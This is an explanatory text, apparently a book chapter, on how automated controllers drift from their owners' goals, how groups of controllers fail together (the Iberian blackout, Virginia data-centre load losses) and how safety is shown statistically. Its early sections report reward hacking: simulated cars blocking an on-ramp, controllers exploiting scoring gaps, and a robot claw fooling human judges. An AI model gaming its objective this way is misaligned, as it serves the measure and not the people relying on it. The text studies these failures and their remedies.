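A controller can stay within every limit, and stop safely when it cannot cope, but still do the wrong job. Engineers can rarely measure what the owners want directly, such as smooth traffic or a comfortable building, so they give the controller a proxy objective, a related quantity that they can measure. The controller's behaviour can then drift away from what people need in two ways, neither of which requires it to have intentions. It may score well on the proxy by means nobody wanted, or it may learn from data that its own decisions produced.

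### High scores by unwanted means

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied a simulated highway where a few automated cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. They trained the cars to raise average speed, as a proxy for short journeys. The cars learned to block the on-ramp, so traffic already on the highway ran freely while the drivers behind the automated cars never got on.

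An example with invented numbers shows why blocking the ramp scores well. Suppose there are 100 cars on the highway and 20 on the ramp. If the 20 merge, all 120 cars travel at 20 metres a second. If the ramp stays blocked, 100 cars travel at 30 metres a second and 20 stand still, for an average of 25. Blocking the ramp therefore raises the score by a quarter, even though 20 drivers never arrive.

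Laidlaw and colleagues then scored the cars by total commute time, in thousands, with zero being perfect. Cars that followed a standard model of human driving scored −2.28, and cars trained directly on commute time scored −0.93. The cars trained on average speed scored −57.38, about 25 times worse than the human model.

Laidlaw and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that optimising a reasonable proxy leaves people worse off than the existing way of doing things, which they call the base policy. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because faster traffic goes with shorter journeys in ordinary driving. The correlation fails only in situations that almost never occur in ordinary driving, such as cars parked indefinitely on a ramp. An engineer who checked the proxy against past traffic data would therefore have found nothing wrong.

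Designers can also give sensible goals the wrong weights, or measure a goal in too small an area, such as speed only near the merge. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) includes both errors among its nine flawed proxies. Wrong weights may explain a result in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024). In a simulated data centre, a learned controller outscored a rule-based one by using much less energy, although this apparently led to more temperature violations.

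A grid controller can sometimes score better by causing a blackout than by keeping the power on. Suppose it loses one point for every minute of a 100-minute test, so it finishes with −100 if it keeps the power on throughout. If it causes a blackout after five minutes, which ends the test and loses it another 50 points, it finishes with −55. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns that a controller could learn to crash the grid early for this reason, and uses a reward that is positive in most situations and never very negative.

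### Free heat and cold empty rooms

Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *The Smart Buildings Challenge*, describe a contest for controllers that heat, cool and ventilate simulated offices. Every five minutes each controller receives

score = 0.6 × comfort − 0.2 × energy cost − 0.2 × carbon emissions

The comfort score is zero at best and turns negative when an occupied room is too hot or too cold. The organisers enforce minimum ventilation so that a controller can't save energy by shutting off the air.

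Other gaps remained. Shieh and Fu (2026), in *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings*, point out that nothing in the score limits how cold an empty building gets. In a real building the pipes could freeze, but the simulator doesn't model freezing. It also charges for gas according to the water temperature the controller requests, while the heat from the reheat coils, which act like radiators, depends on the tank's actual temperature. A controller can therefore request cool water while the tank is still hot and get heat without being charged for it.

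Shieh and Fu avoided this by always requesting the maximum temperature. One of the contest's hand-written baselines had benefited from the error, and its score was 5.6% worse once they corrected the billing. A scoring error can therefore inflate the score of a simple controller that nobody trained to exploit it.

### A driving score that ignores direction

NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving software, gives each planned manoeuvre a score between 0 and 1 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and riding comfortably. Its original version gives no weight to driving in the right direction. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of manoeuvres that matched on the other measures, but one manoeuvre in each pair went the wrong way for about nine metres. The average difference in score within a pair was 0.000019.

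After reinforcement learning, one driving planner's score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its lane-keeping score fell from 0.860 to 0.802 and its direction score from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on its overall score and most of the other measures. Optimising an incomplete score therefore doesn't always worsen the behaviour it leaves out, though NoRD started from a low score and had more room to improve.

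A second experiment tested whether the gains depended on how the simulator carried out the plans. The planners made a new plan every half second in 288 difficult scenes. In one version, a simulated steering and speed controller followed each plan approximately. In the other, the simulator put the car exactly where the plan said. For the planner Qwen-Drive, reinforcement learning cut road departures from 66 to 27 with the simulated controller but raised them from 26 to 111 when the car followed the plan exactly.

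Earlier runs with exact placement give a clue to the cause. About 83% of the trained planner's plans had the car slowing down shortly afterwards, but each new plan raised the intended speed for the same moment by an average of 2.2 metres a second, which kept postponing the slowdown. Zhu and colleagues have not isolated the reason for this. Their result is still a reason for car makers to retest a planner after changing the steering software beneath it, even if the planner itself is unchanged.

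### A twisted waist and a foot that stayed down

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot and, for rough ground, removed the penalty for twisting the waist, following settings from a different robot. The waist turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there at every step. The twisted robot earned a higher reward than a corrected version (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% of the time against 5.3%), so anyone who looked only at those figures would have chosen it.

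The tests that decide when a robot is ready for harder training can have similar flaws. Bora's robot was learning to lift one leg, and the training program raised the target height whenever the average error across the joints stayed below 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees. The robot passed this test all seven times, yet the hip that should have lifted the leg was off target by 59 degrees and both feet stayed on the ground. Averaging can hide an error this large, because if one of ten joints is off by about one radian for 30% of the movement, it adds only 0.03 radians to the average. Bora's remedy was to test the largest error and require the foot to leave the floor.

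A test can mislead even if it plays no part in training. In Bora's simulations, 88% of robots fell after a sideways push of 0.5 metres a second, but only 50% fell after a push of 2 metres a second from the same side. The program started all the robots together, so every push came at the same point in the stride, and adding more robots would have repeated the error. When the pushes came at random times and from four directions, 3% of walking robots fell at the lower speed and 47% at the higher. These figures come from one simulated robot, but averages and synchronised tests are common, so factories should check for both problems.

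Having a person judge the behaviour directly does not necessarily solve the problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched a robot claw on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The claw learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

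### Making a proxy harder to exploit

One remedy is to penalise a controller for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

proxy score − λ × distance from the base policy's behaviour

The distance compares how often each policy reaches each situation. This matters more than comparing individual actions, because small changes in action can add up to a very different outcome. The weight λ is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true goal under the base policy. This factor falls from 0.8 at a correlation of 0.6 to 0.44 at 0.9, so a better proxy needs a smaller weight. In the highway simulation, the best version of this method scored −1.15, roughly half the loss of the human driving model.

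*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) treats the true goal as unknown and trains the controller against the worst goal that would have the same correlation with the proxy. It reports better worst-case results than the earlier method in every environment tested. Both methods need an estimate of the correlation, and both discourage unfamiliar behaviour even when it would be an improvement.

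Designers can also take a requirement out of the score. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes enforcing a minimum supply of fresh air outside the learned controller, so the controller can't sacrifice air quality to save energy. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty, since someone still has to choose them. This is true, but a minimum fresh-air rate is much easier to specify than how much electricity extra fresh air is worth.

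### A forecast that creates its own demand

A controller can also drift away from what people need when its objective looks harmless, such as forecasting accurately. In this invented example, a grid company reserves as much capacity in a district as its controller forecasts. Reserved capacity attracts load, because businesses such as vehicle-charging companies prefer places where they can connect quickly. Demand in megawatts is

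demand = 50 + 0.5 × forecast

After each round, the company retrains the controller on the demand it has just observed.

| Round | Forecast (MW) | Demand (MW) | Error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 3 | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| 4 | 95 | 97.5 | 2.5 |

The forecast approaches 100 megawatts and its error halves each time, so the controller appears to be improving. But demand would have been 50 megawatts if no capacity had been reserved, so the controller has doubled it. The forecast error is the same whether or not the extra demand was worth building for. The increase may be welcome if the new businesses are useful and had nowhere else to go. If they would have done just as well in a district with spare capacity, the company has built equipment for 50 megawatts unnecessarily.

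Demand depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. If each reserved megawatt attracted 0.9 megawatts of load instead of 0.5, demand would approach 500 megawatts, and if it attracted a full megawatt, demand would never settle.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use that name for predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Traffic forecasts are one of their examples, since drivers avoid roads where they expect a jam. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model:

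- A stable model has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.
- An optimal model has the lowest error of all the models when each is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

In the grid example, a forecast of 100 is both stable and optimal, because its error is zero. The stable and optimal forecasts differ in Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, if the forecast chance of heads is 0.5 + θ, the real chance is 0.7 + 0.2 × θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the forecast is 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time.

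The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, so a grid forecaster could be optimal by making demand more predictable, whether or not that suited customers.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error measure is mathematically well behaved and the data does not respond too strongly to changes in the model. Without those conditions, retraining may never converge. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) adds that a stable model can be far worse than the optimal one, and gives a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error.

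### Training that selects for influence

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning program will exploit its influence over its own data. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a program's inputs that the program itself causes.

In the researchers' simplest test, a program had to predict two random quantities that both averaged zero, so the intended answer was zero for each. They added a loophole in which predicting more than 0.5 for one quantity stopped the other from varying at the next step, making it easier to predict. Programs given ordinary training, which corrects only the current error, kept giving the intended answer.

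The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to make the wrong prediction now to have smaller errors later. The researchers had not asked for this or changed the measure of success, but the selection step favoured copies that had made their own later predictions easier.

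Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news recommender over 20 trials. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster. The extra shift appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that less accurate recommenders could not exploit the loophole. The researchers designed the simulation to allow such shifts, so the experiment shows that the training method can increase them, but not how common they are in practice.

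A grid company could create the same kind of selection without noticing. Suppose it runs a separate forecaster in each of 20 districts and every year copies the most accurate ones to the others. If generous forecasts attract data centres, whose demand is steadier than homes', the districts with generous forecasts will soon have the smallest errors. The company will then copy those forecasters to the other districts.

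Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating programs among copies of the environment, so that no program would benefit from the changes it had caused. Rotation worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender. On a grid, it would also require districts similar enough to swap forecasters.

### When feedback is harmless or useful

A controller is meant to change the system, so much of this feedback is desirable. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alert that prompts the driver to brake, which makes the alert's prediction false. Similarly, a controller that predicts an overloaded line and shifts car charging to the night has worked as intended if the overload never happens.

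Feedback is usually harmless when people set a fixed target independently of the controller's data. Automatic generation control changes the frequency it measures, but its target stays at 50 or 60 hertz, so any drift shows up as an error. In the invented example, the forecaster's target was actual demand, so the target moved as the forecaster changed demand.

Useful feedback can still spoil the data for retraining. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model that rated patients with asthma at lower risk from pneumonia because doctors already treated them more aggressively. The same could happen in a factory where software flags vibrating motors and technicians repair them before they fail. A model retrained on the factory's records may learn that vibration is harmless. The factory can avoid this by recording each repair and treating the repaired motor's outcome as unknown.

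### What the checks cost

The most direct check is to track outcomes that the controller does not optimise, such as the longest wait on a ramp, the angle of each robot joint or the temperature in empty rooms. The records should include extremes as well as averages. On live infrastructure, this means paying for more sensors and for people to study the results. The check is still needed after the new measures are added to the controller's score. When Zhu and colleagues rescored one planner with a broader formula that included lane keeping, its total score still rose after training, even though its lane keeping got worse.

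Another check is to vary the controller's decisions at random, or switch it off for some periods, and compare the results. In the forecast example, the company could reserve an extra 10 megawatts in eight randomly chosen weeks out of 16. If demand is five megawatts higher in those weeks, each reserved megawatt attracts half a megawatt of load. If weekly demand also varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of four megawatts, the standard error of the comparison is

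4 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 2 megawatts

An effect of five megawatts would therefore probably stand out. At an assumed price of $5 per megawatt per hour, the extra capacity would cost about $67,000. Adding capacity is safer than withholding it, because withholding it might cause shortages. But the test works only for customers who respond within a week, such as car-charging companies, and not for a data centre that takes years to build.

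*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments in two commercial buildings that compared a learned cooling controller with the existing one. The learned controller recommended settings and handed control back when it had no safe action. Such trials can be expensive. If a new controller saves $1,000 a day, running the old one for 30 days of a 60-day trial gives up $30,000 in savings. Each controller must also run long enough at a time for the effects of the previous one to fade, because a building stays warm or cool for hours. Some safety functions, such as protection relays, should never be disabled for a trial.

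Comparing a learned controller with a simple rule shows whether the controller is worth having, but the answer depends on how well engineers have tuned the rule. On Shieh and Fu's hardest set of simulated buildings, their controller's loss was 84% lower than that of the contest's baseline, 29% lower than that of a basic version of a standard industry rule set, and only 4% lower than that of a tuned version. The advantage over the tuned version shrank to 1.4% when both controllers also had to keep empty rooms from falling much below 5 °C.

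A fair comparison therefore requires an engineer to spend weeks on a controller that the company hopes to replace. Simulation reduces this work, but *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that simplified assumptions about load or occupancy inflate simulated performance. The Darmstadt heating controller was cheaper than the old rules in simulation but slightly more expensive on the real equipment.

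Someone should also check who bears the curtailment or delay that the controller causes. One problem in *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of test problems for grid controllers, rewards the controller for reducing the energy lost in the wires and counts voltage violations separately. The controller can reduce losses by curtailing customers' demand, but neither the reward nor the violation count includes the electricity those customers go without.

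Averages can hide this burden too. Suppose a controller curtails 2% of the total solar output of 1,000 similar homes to keep the voltage down. If it makes the whole cut at the 50 homes at the far end of the line, where curtailment lowers the voltage most, those homes lose 40% of their output. In a warehouse, a controller that minimises the robots' travel time may repeatedly make the same workers wait at a crossing.

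To find such cases, the operator needs records for each home, ramp or workstation, which cost money to collect and can reveal people's habits. Correcting them can also make the overall result worse. Spreading the solar curtailment evenly would increase the total, because homes near the substation have less effect on the voltage at the far end. The grid company has to decide how much extra curtailment to accept for fairness, since a controller that minimises only the total will keep curtailing the same 50 homes.

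## Testing how many controllers behave together

An engineer can test one controller thoroughly and still not know how thousands will behave when they share a grid, a road or a warehouse. Each controller changes the conditions the others measure, so a group can fail even when every controller in it works as designed.

### How groups fail

In a cascade, each unit that disconnects makes conditions worse for the rest, as happened with the ten solar farms in the earlier example.

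Groups can also oscillate. Suppose the voltage at the 400-kilovolt substation is 4 kilovolts too high, so the grid needs to absorb another 200 megavars. If ten controllers measure this error at the same moment and each orders the full 200, together they absorb 2,000 megavars and the voltage ends up 36 kilovolts too low. In general, if n controllers each correct a share g of the error,

new error = old error × (1 − n × g)

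Suppose g is 0.1. Tested alone, one of these controllers is slow but stable, since it removes a tenth of the error at each step. Ten together remove the whole error in one step. With 15, the system overshoots by half the original error and then settles. With 20, it swings back and forth indefinitely, and with 25, each swing is 50% larger than the last.

Cars in a line can amplify a disturbance in a similar way. If each car's cruise control slows it by 10% more than the car ahead slowed, a slowdown of 1 metre a second at the front grows to 6.7 metres a second by the twentieth car behind. If each car slows by 5% less than the one ahead, the slowdown shrinks to about 0.4 metres a second by the same point. A test with only two cars would barely show the difference.

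Controllers can produce a synchronised response without any fault if they all receive the same signal. If a warehouse's traffic software reports a jam in one aisle to 80 mobile robots, and all 80 switch to the next-shortest route, they will jam that route instead. A common-cause failure also affects many units at once, but it starts with a shared fault, such as a bug in the software version that runs on a whole vehicle fleet.

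### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) presents their technical findings and leaves liability to national authorities.

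The panel found no single cause of the blackout. The grid had been oscillating beforehand, and the voltage fell during the oscillations, so operators disconnected some of the reactors that normally hold it down. Spanish and French operators then followed an agreed procedure that stopped the oscillations but left transmission lines more lightly loaded. This raised the voltage, though at first it stayed within its permitted range.

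Most of Spain's wind and solar plants did nothing to bring the voltage down, because they ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output whatever the voltage. If a solar farm with inverters rated at 100 megavolt-amperes delivers 90 megawatts at a power factor of 0.98, it absorbs 18 megavars. If its owner then halves its output, perhaps because the price has fallen, it absorbs only 9. Fifty such farms would together absorb about 460 megavars less, enough to raise the voltage at the 400-kilovolt substation by 9 kilovolts. Yet at 45 megawatts, each farm could absorb up to 89 megavars.

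Spain could have used this spare capacity. The American power industry research institute EPRI (2025) noted that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used this ability. The grid operator planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025.

Conventional power stations were also supposed to help. The rules required them to follow their reactive power targets at least 75% of the time, but did not specify how they should respond to fast changes and set no financial penalty for falling short. According to the panel, some stations did not meet the 75% requirement.

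The safety margin was also small. Spain allows up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, so a voltage within the Spanish limit could be close to the level at which power plants disconnect. Many plants' protection settings either broke the rules or did not suit the wider grid, and the cascade took less than half a minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants supplying 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada. |
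| 12:33:16 | Solar plants supplying 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants supplying 928 megawatts disconnect in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres. |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency is falling, and generators in Spain and Portugal lose synchronism, meaning that they no longer turn in step with the rest of continental Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected. |

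In the first of these events, a generator's transformer tripped, and the plants behind it stopped absorbing reactive power from the grid. The voltage rose and disconnected more plants, which also stopped absorbing reactive power. Small generators, including household solar panels, disconnected too. Local networks then drew more power from the transmission grid, which changed the flows so that some lines carried less power and produced more reactive power.

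The three losses totaled 2,010 megawatts in 20 seconds. European rules require continental Europe's grid operators to hold enough fast reserve for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, so the grid could probably have survived the initial power shortage if the voltage had stayed under control. Automatic load shedding started in both countries, but it could not stop the collapse because high voltage was driving it.

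The relays, inverters and voltage regulators all followed fixed settings and rules, and no learned AI was involved. Automatic disconnections contributed to the collapse, which is an argument for less automation, but manual control failed too. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff could not connect the rest in time because each manual switching operation took too long. Only 24 seconds passed between the first major loss and the separation from France.

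The panel's findings therefore support automating some decisions and changing the settings of existing automatic controls. A relay that protects one plant should account for how disconnecting that plant affects others nearby, and a reactor that has to respond within seconds needs an automatic switch. The panel recommended better voltage control by generators, a review of protection settings, and defence plans that can cope with fast changes in voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the investigation, describes these solutions as deployable with existing technology.

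### Data centres that disconnect together

Virginia has had the opposite problem, a loss of demand instead of supply. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Equipment at both ends of the line automatically tried to reconnect it three times, in case the fault had cleared. The fault persisted, so the line had six short circuits in 82 seconds. According to the *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, the protection system cleared each one correctly, in 42 to 66 milliseconds.

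Each short circuit briefly cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand then disconnected from the grid, none of it through the grid companies' own equipment. Many of the data centres counted voltage dips. Typically, a site would switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay there until someone reconnected it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts dropped off and did not return for hours.

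Both rules make sense separately. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, so reconnecting often restores the line within seconds. Repeated dips in a data centre's supply can signal a longer outage, and both its computers and its cooling equipment are sensitive to voltage. Together, the rules turned one failed part into a loss the size of a large power station's output, which grid operators had not anticipated.

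The shared rule mattered more than the size of any one site. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 places where data centres drew power, each of which lost between 2 and 85 megawatts. Suppose there are 60 equal loads of 25 megawatts, each with a 5% chance of dropping off after a fault. The average loss is 75 megawatts per fault, whether or not the loads act independently. If they act independently, the loss exceeds 200 megawatts in only about three faults out of 1,000. If they all follow the same rule, 95 faults out of 100 cause no loss and the other five cause a loss of 1,500 megawatts, which an operator who planned for the average would be unprepared for.

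A similar loss followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. A badly tightened connection had apparently overheated, and a conductor pulled loose from a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. According to PJM, the grid operator there and in much of the eastern United States, about 3,800 megawatts of demand switched to backup power without warning. The first wave, of 2,970 megawatts, raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect in a cascade like the one in Spain. These figures are preliminary, and the two waves add up to somewhat more than the stated total.

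The grid stayed up this time. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that the frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz and that PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. PJM lost less than 4% of its demand, which was almost 100,000 megawatts. Capacitors, which raise voltage, also disconnected automatically because the voltage was high, and operators took further action. Two reactors came on about two and a half and three and a half minutes after the first wave, which would have been too late in Spain.

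The chair of PJM's operating committee said the data centres should have stayed connected, because the protection system had cleared the fault normally. PJM had already seen wind and solar inverters disconnect during minor disturbances, and it adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019.

### Standards for large computational loads

At the time of the July 2026 event, no NERC reliability standard applied to data centres. That spring, NERC (2026) had prepared an alert asking for essential actions on the modelling, monitoring, protection and control of these loads while it wrote standards. The alert applied to companies already registered with NERC, which had to report their progress by 3 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

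Six days before the event, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to follow a firmer timetable. *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) requires a first set of standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for the next set by 1 March 2027. The draft standards passed their final industry ballot in October. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that they would cover computational loads of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above.

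Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. Texas RE, NERC's regional body in Texas, had estimated that FERC would approve the first standards in the first quarter of 2027.

These standards would help grid companies foresee another event like those in Virginia, but would not by themselves prevent one. As PJM described the drafts in August, they require grid companies to set conditions for connecting data centres and to collect the data needed to model when a site will disconnect, stay connected through a disturbance or recover. They do not specify how large a voltage dip a data centre must withstand without disconnecting. NERC has drafted a paper proposing a minimum, which PJM expects to become part of a standard in 2027.

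The 50-megawatt threshold could also leave a gap. The loads that dropped off in July 2024 averaged about 25 megawatts at each connection. The rule adds up a site's connections, so some of these loads may belong to sites above the threshold. But a group of smaller sites with the same settings could drop off together without the rule covering any of them.

### Staggering responses

Very small devices can cause a large disturbance too. If 430,000 electric car chargers of 7 kilowatts each start at the same moment, they add

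430,000 × 7 kilowatts = 3,010 megawatts

This is about the same as the 3,000-megawatt imbalance that continental Europe's fast reserves are designed to cover. It would use up the whole reserve, leaving nothing for a power station that failed at the same time. Europe has millions of electric cars, and this could happen without anyone making a mistake, because the chargers might all be set to start when the price of electricity falls on the hour.

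The simplest remedy is the random delay suggested earlier for home batteries. With delays of up to ten minutes, demand rises by about 5 megawatts a second, so after 30 seconds it has grown by 150 megawatts instead of 3,010. This gives power stations time to increase their output. The delay should be built into each charger, because a central server that released the chargers in batches could fail and release them all at once.

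The Iberian findings support limiting how fast generators can change their output. Some Spanish generators had no such limit, and the panel found that their changes could affect voltage about as abruptly as switching equipment on or off. NERC similarly advises grid companies to agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect after a disturbance, since 1,500 megawatts of data centres returning together could cause a second one.

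Random delays do not suit emergencies. If chargers are meant to stop when the frequency falls, they must do so within seconds.

### Diverse settings

If all 430,000 chargers stop at 49.9 hertz, the grid suddenly has 3,010 megawatts too much supply. The frequency rises, the chargers restart, and the cycle may repeat. Designers can instead spread the chargers' thresholds evenly between 49.9 and 49.7 hertz, so that each further fall of 0.01 hertz stops only about 150 megawatts of charging.

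Different thresholds work less well against a cascade. The ten solar farms had thresholds half a kilovolt apart and still all disconnected, because each disconnection raised the voltage by about 0.6 kilovolts. With thresholds one kilovolt apart, the first farm would disconnect at 424 kilovolts and the voltage would rise to 424.6, but the second farm would stay connected because its threshold would be 425. But 100 farms of the same size would need thresholds spread over more than 60 kilovolts, far more than the equipment could tolerate. For large groups, it is better for the farms to absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises.

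Using different equipment doesn't help if it all follows the same rule. Data centres in Virginia used several kinds of backup system. Some return to the grid within moments of a brief dip, while others, which have diesel engines, typically wait for someone to reconnect them. NERC notes that designers can add the three-dip rule to different kinds of battery system, which then behave alike after the third dip. A designer therefore has to check the settings as well as the list of suppliers.

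### Damping

The designer can damp the ten voltage controllers' oscillations, or make them die away, by reducing the share of the error that each controller corrects or by letting one controller coordinate the rest. A smaller share slows the correction if some units are out of service, and a coordinator creates a single point of failure. The designer also has to recalculate the share when the group grows. With a share of g = 0.1, adding an eleventh controller causes a slight overshoot, and adding a twenty-first makes the group unstable.

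The same principle applies to the 80 warehouse robots. If each robot switches aisles with a probability of one in four, about 20 move at first, and the rest can decide after the software has measured the effect. Some robots will wait longer than if they had moved straight away, but fewer will travel to an aisle that fills up before they arrive.

In Spain, the measures that damped the oscillations also raised the voltage shortly before the cascade. The panel lists this as one of many contributing factors, and leaving the oscillations alone would also have been dangerous. Engineers who design such measures need to test their effect on voltage as well as on the oscillation.

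### Simulating the whole group

In a joint simulation, engineers put models of all the important controllers into one model of the grid, road or factory, then simulate a disturbance and let the controllers react to one another. For a grid, this means including loads and small generators as well as power stations. NERC advises grid companies to require models of how large loads respond to disturbances, and to study how much demand the grid could lose because of a fault.

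A simulation of the July 2024 event with a single short circuit would have missed most of the loss, because the data centres' rule needed three dips within a minute. The tester has to include the whole sequence of reconnection attempts. Such a simulation could also test remedies, such as having the grid company wait just over a minute between pairs of attempts. No minute would then contain more than two dips, and that rule would never trigger. But the full sequence would take about 130 seconds instead of 82, so customers might wait longer for a line whose fault had cleared. NERC recommends taking data centres into account when setting these delays.

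The simulation also has to include how the controllers' actions change the conditions they respond to. A model that removed the first 2,970 megawatts that disconnected in July 2026 but held the voltage constant would have missed the second wave.

The tester adds units in stages, as in the fallback tests, but continues until the group becomes unstable or reaches its planned size. The tester then repeats the runs with delayed messages, the same faulty setting in every unit, and a mix of old and new software. Tests of cars should include long queues, and tests of warehouse robots should include machines from different suppliers meeting in a narrow aisle, because two robots that each give way may both wait indefinitely.

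A simulation must use the settings that are installed in the field. The Spanish investigation found protection settings that differed from the requirements, so a model that used the required settings would have made the grid look safer than it was. Grid companies can reduce such mismatches by inspecting a sample of sites and comparing the model with recordings of real disturbances.

Such recordings are not always good enough. Phasor measurement units are sensors that take precisely timed readings many times a second. Digital Substation reports that Spain and Portugal had too few of them for investigators to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the blackout. Without more of these sensors, grid companies can't check how well their simulations reproduce that part of the event.

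## Showing that the system is safe enough to release

After these tests, someone has to decide whether the controller is safe enough to use. A long record without accidents is not enough evidence, because serious accidents are so rare that even a poor system can go a long time without one.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller has the same small chance p of failing in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally ask how large p could be before such a clean record would have less than a 5% chance:

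(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a robot makes 300 emergency stops without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about one stop in 100.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would have to drive

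3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years.

That distance is now within reach. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports two fatal crashes that involved Waymo cars, though the cars were not directly responsible for either. Counting both crashes raises the upper limit from 3 ÷ n to 6.3 ÷ n, and the required distance to about 580 million miles.

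It takes much more driving to show that a car is safer than human drivers. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower than theirs, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. Over 5 billion miles it would cause about 43 deaths on average, compared with 54 at the human rate. Chance typically moves a count of 43 up or down by its square root, about 6.6. The gap of 11 is 1.645 times that, which is just enough for 95% confidence. In half of such trials, chance would make the gap too small to reach that level.

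For an 80% chance of success, Kalra and Paddock use

miles = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − r))²

Here h is the human death rate per mile and r is the car's. The formula gives 11 billion miles for a 20% improvement and 215 billion for a 5% improvement, because the required distance grows with the inverse square of the gap between h and r. Crashes are far more common than deaths, so 65 million miles would be enough to show a 20% reduction in reported crashes. Most studies therefore count crashes and injuries, although a car that crashes less often does not necessarily cause fewer deaths.

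### Integrity levels for machines

Factories face the same difficulty. A safety function, such as the circuit that stops a robot when someone comes too close, may be allowed to fail dangerously only once in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, which is about 3,400 years for one unit. A thousand units could accumulate those hours in 3.4 years, but by then the manufacturer might have changed the design.

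IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions in frequent or continuous use, they are:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free time one unit would need |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | Below 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | Below 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | Below 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

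Engineers therefore test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole. Suppose either of two channels can stop a robot, each fails dangerously once in a million hours, and staff test both every 8,760 hours, or once a year. If the channels fail independently, both are out of action at a rate of about

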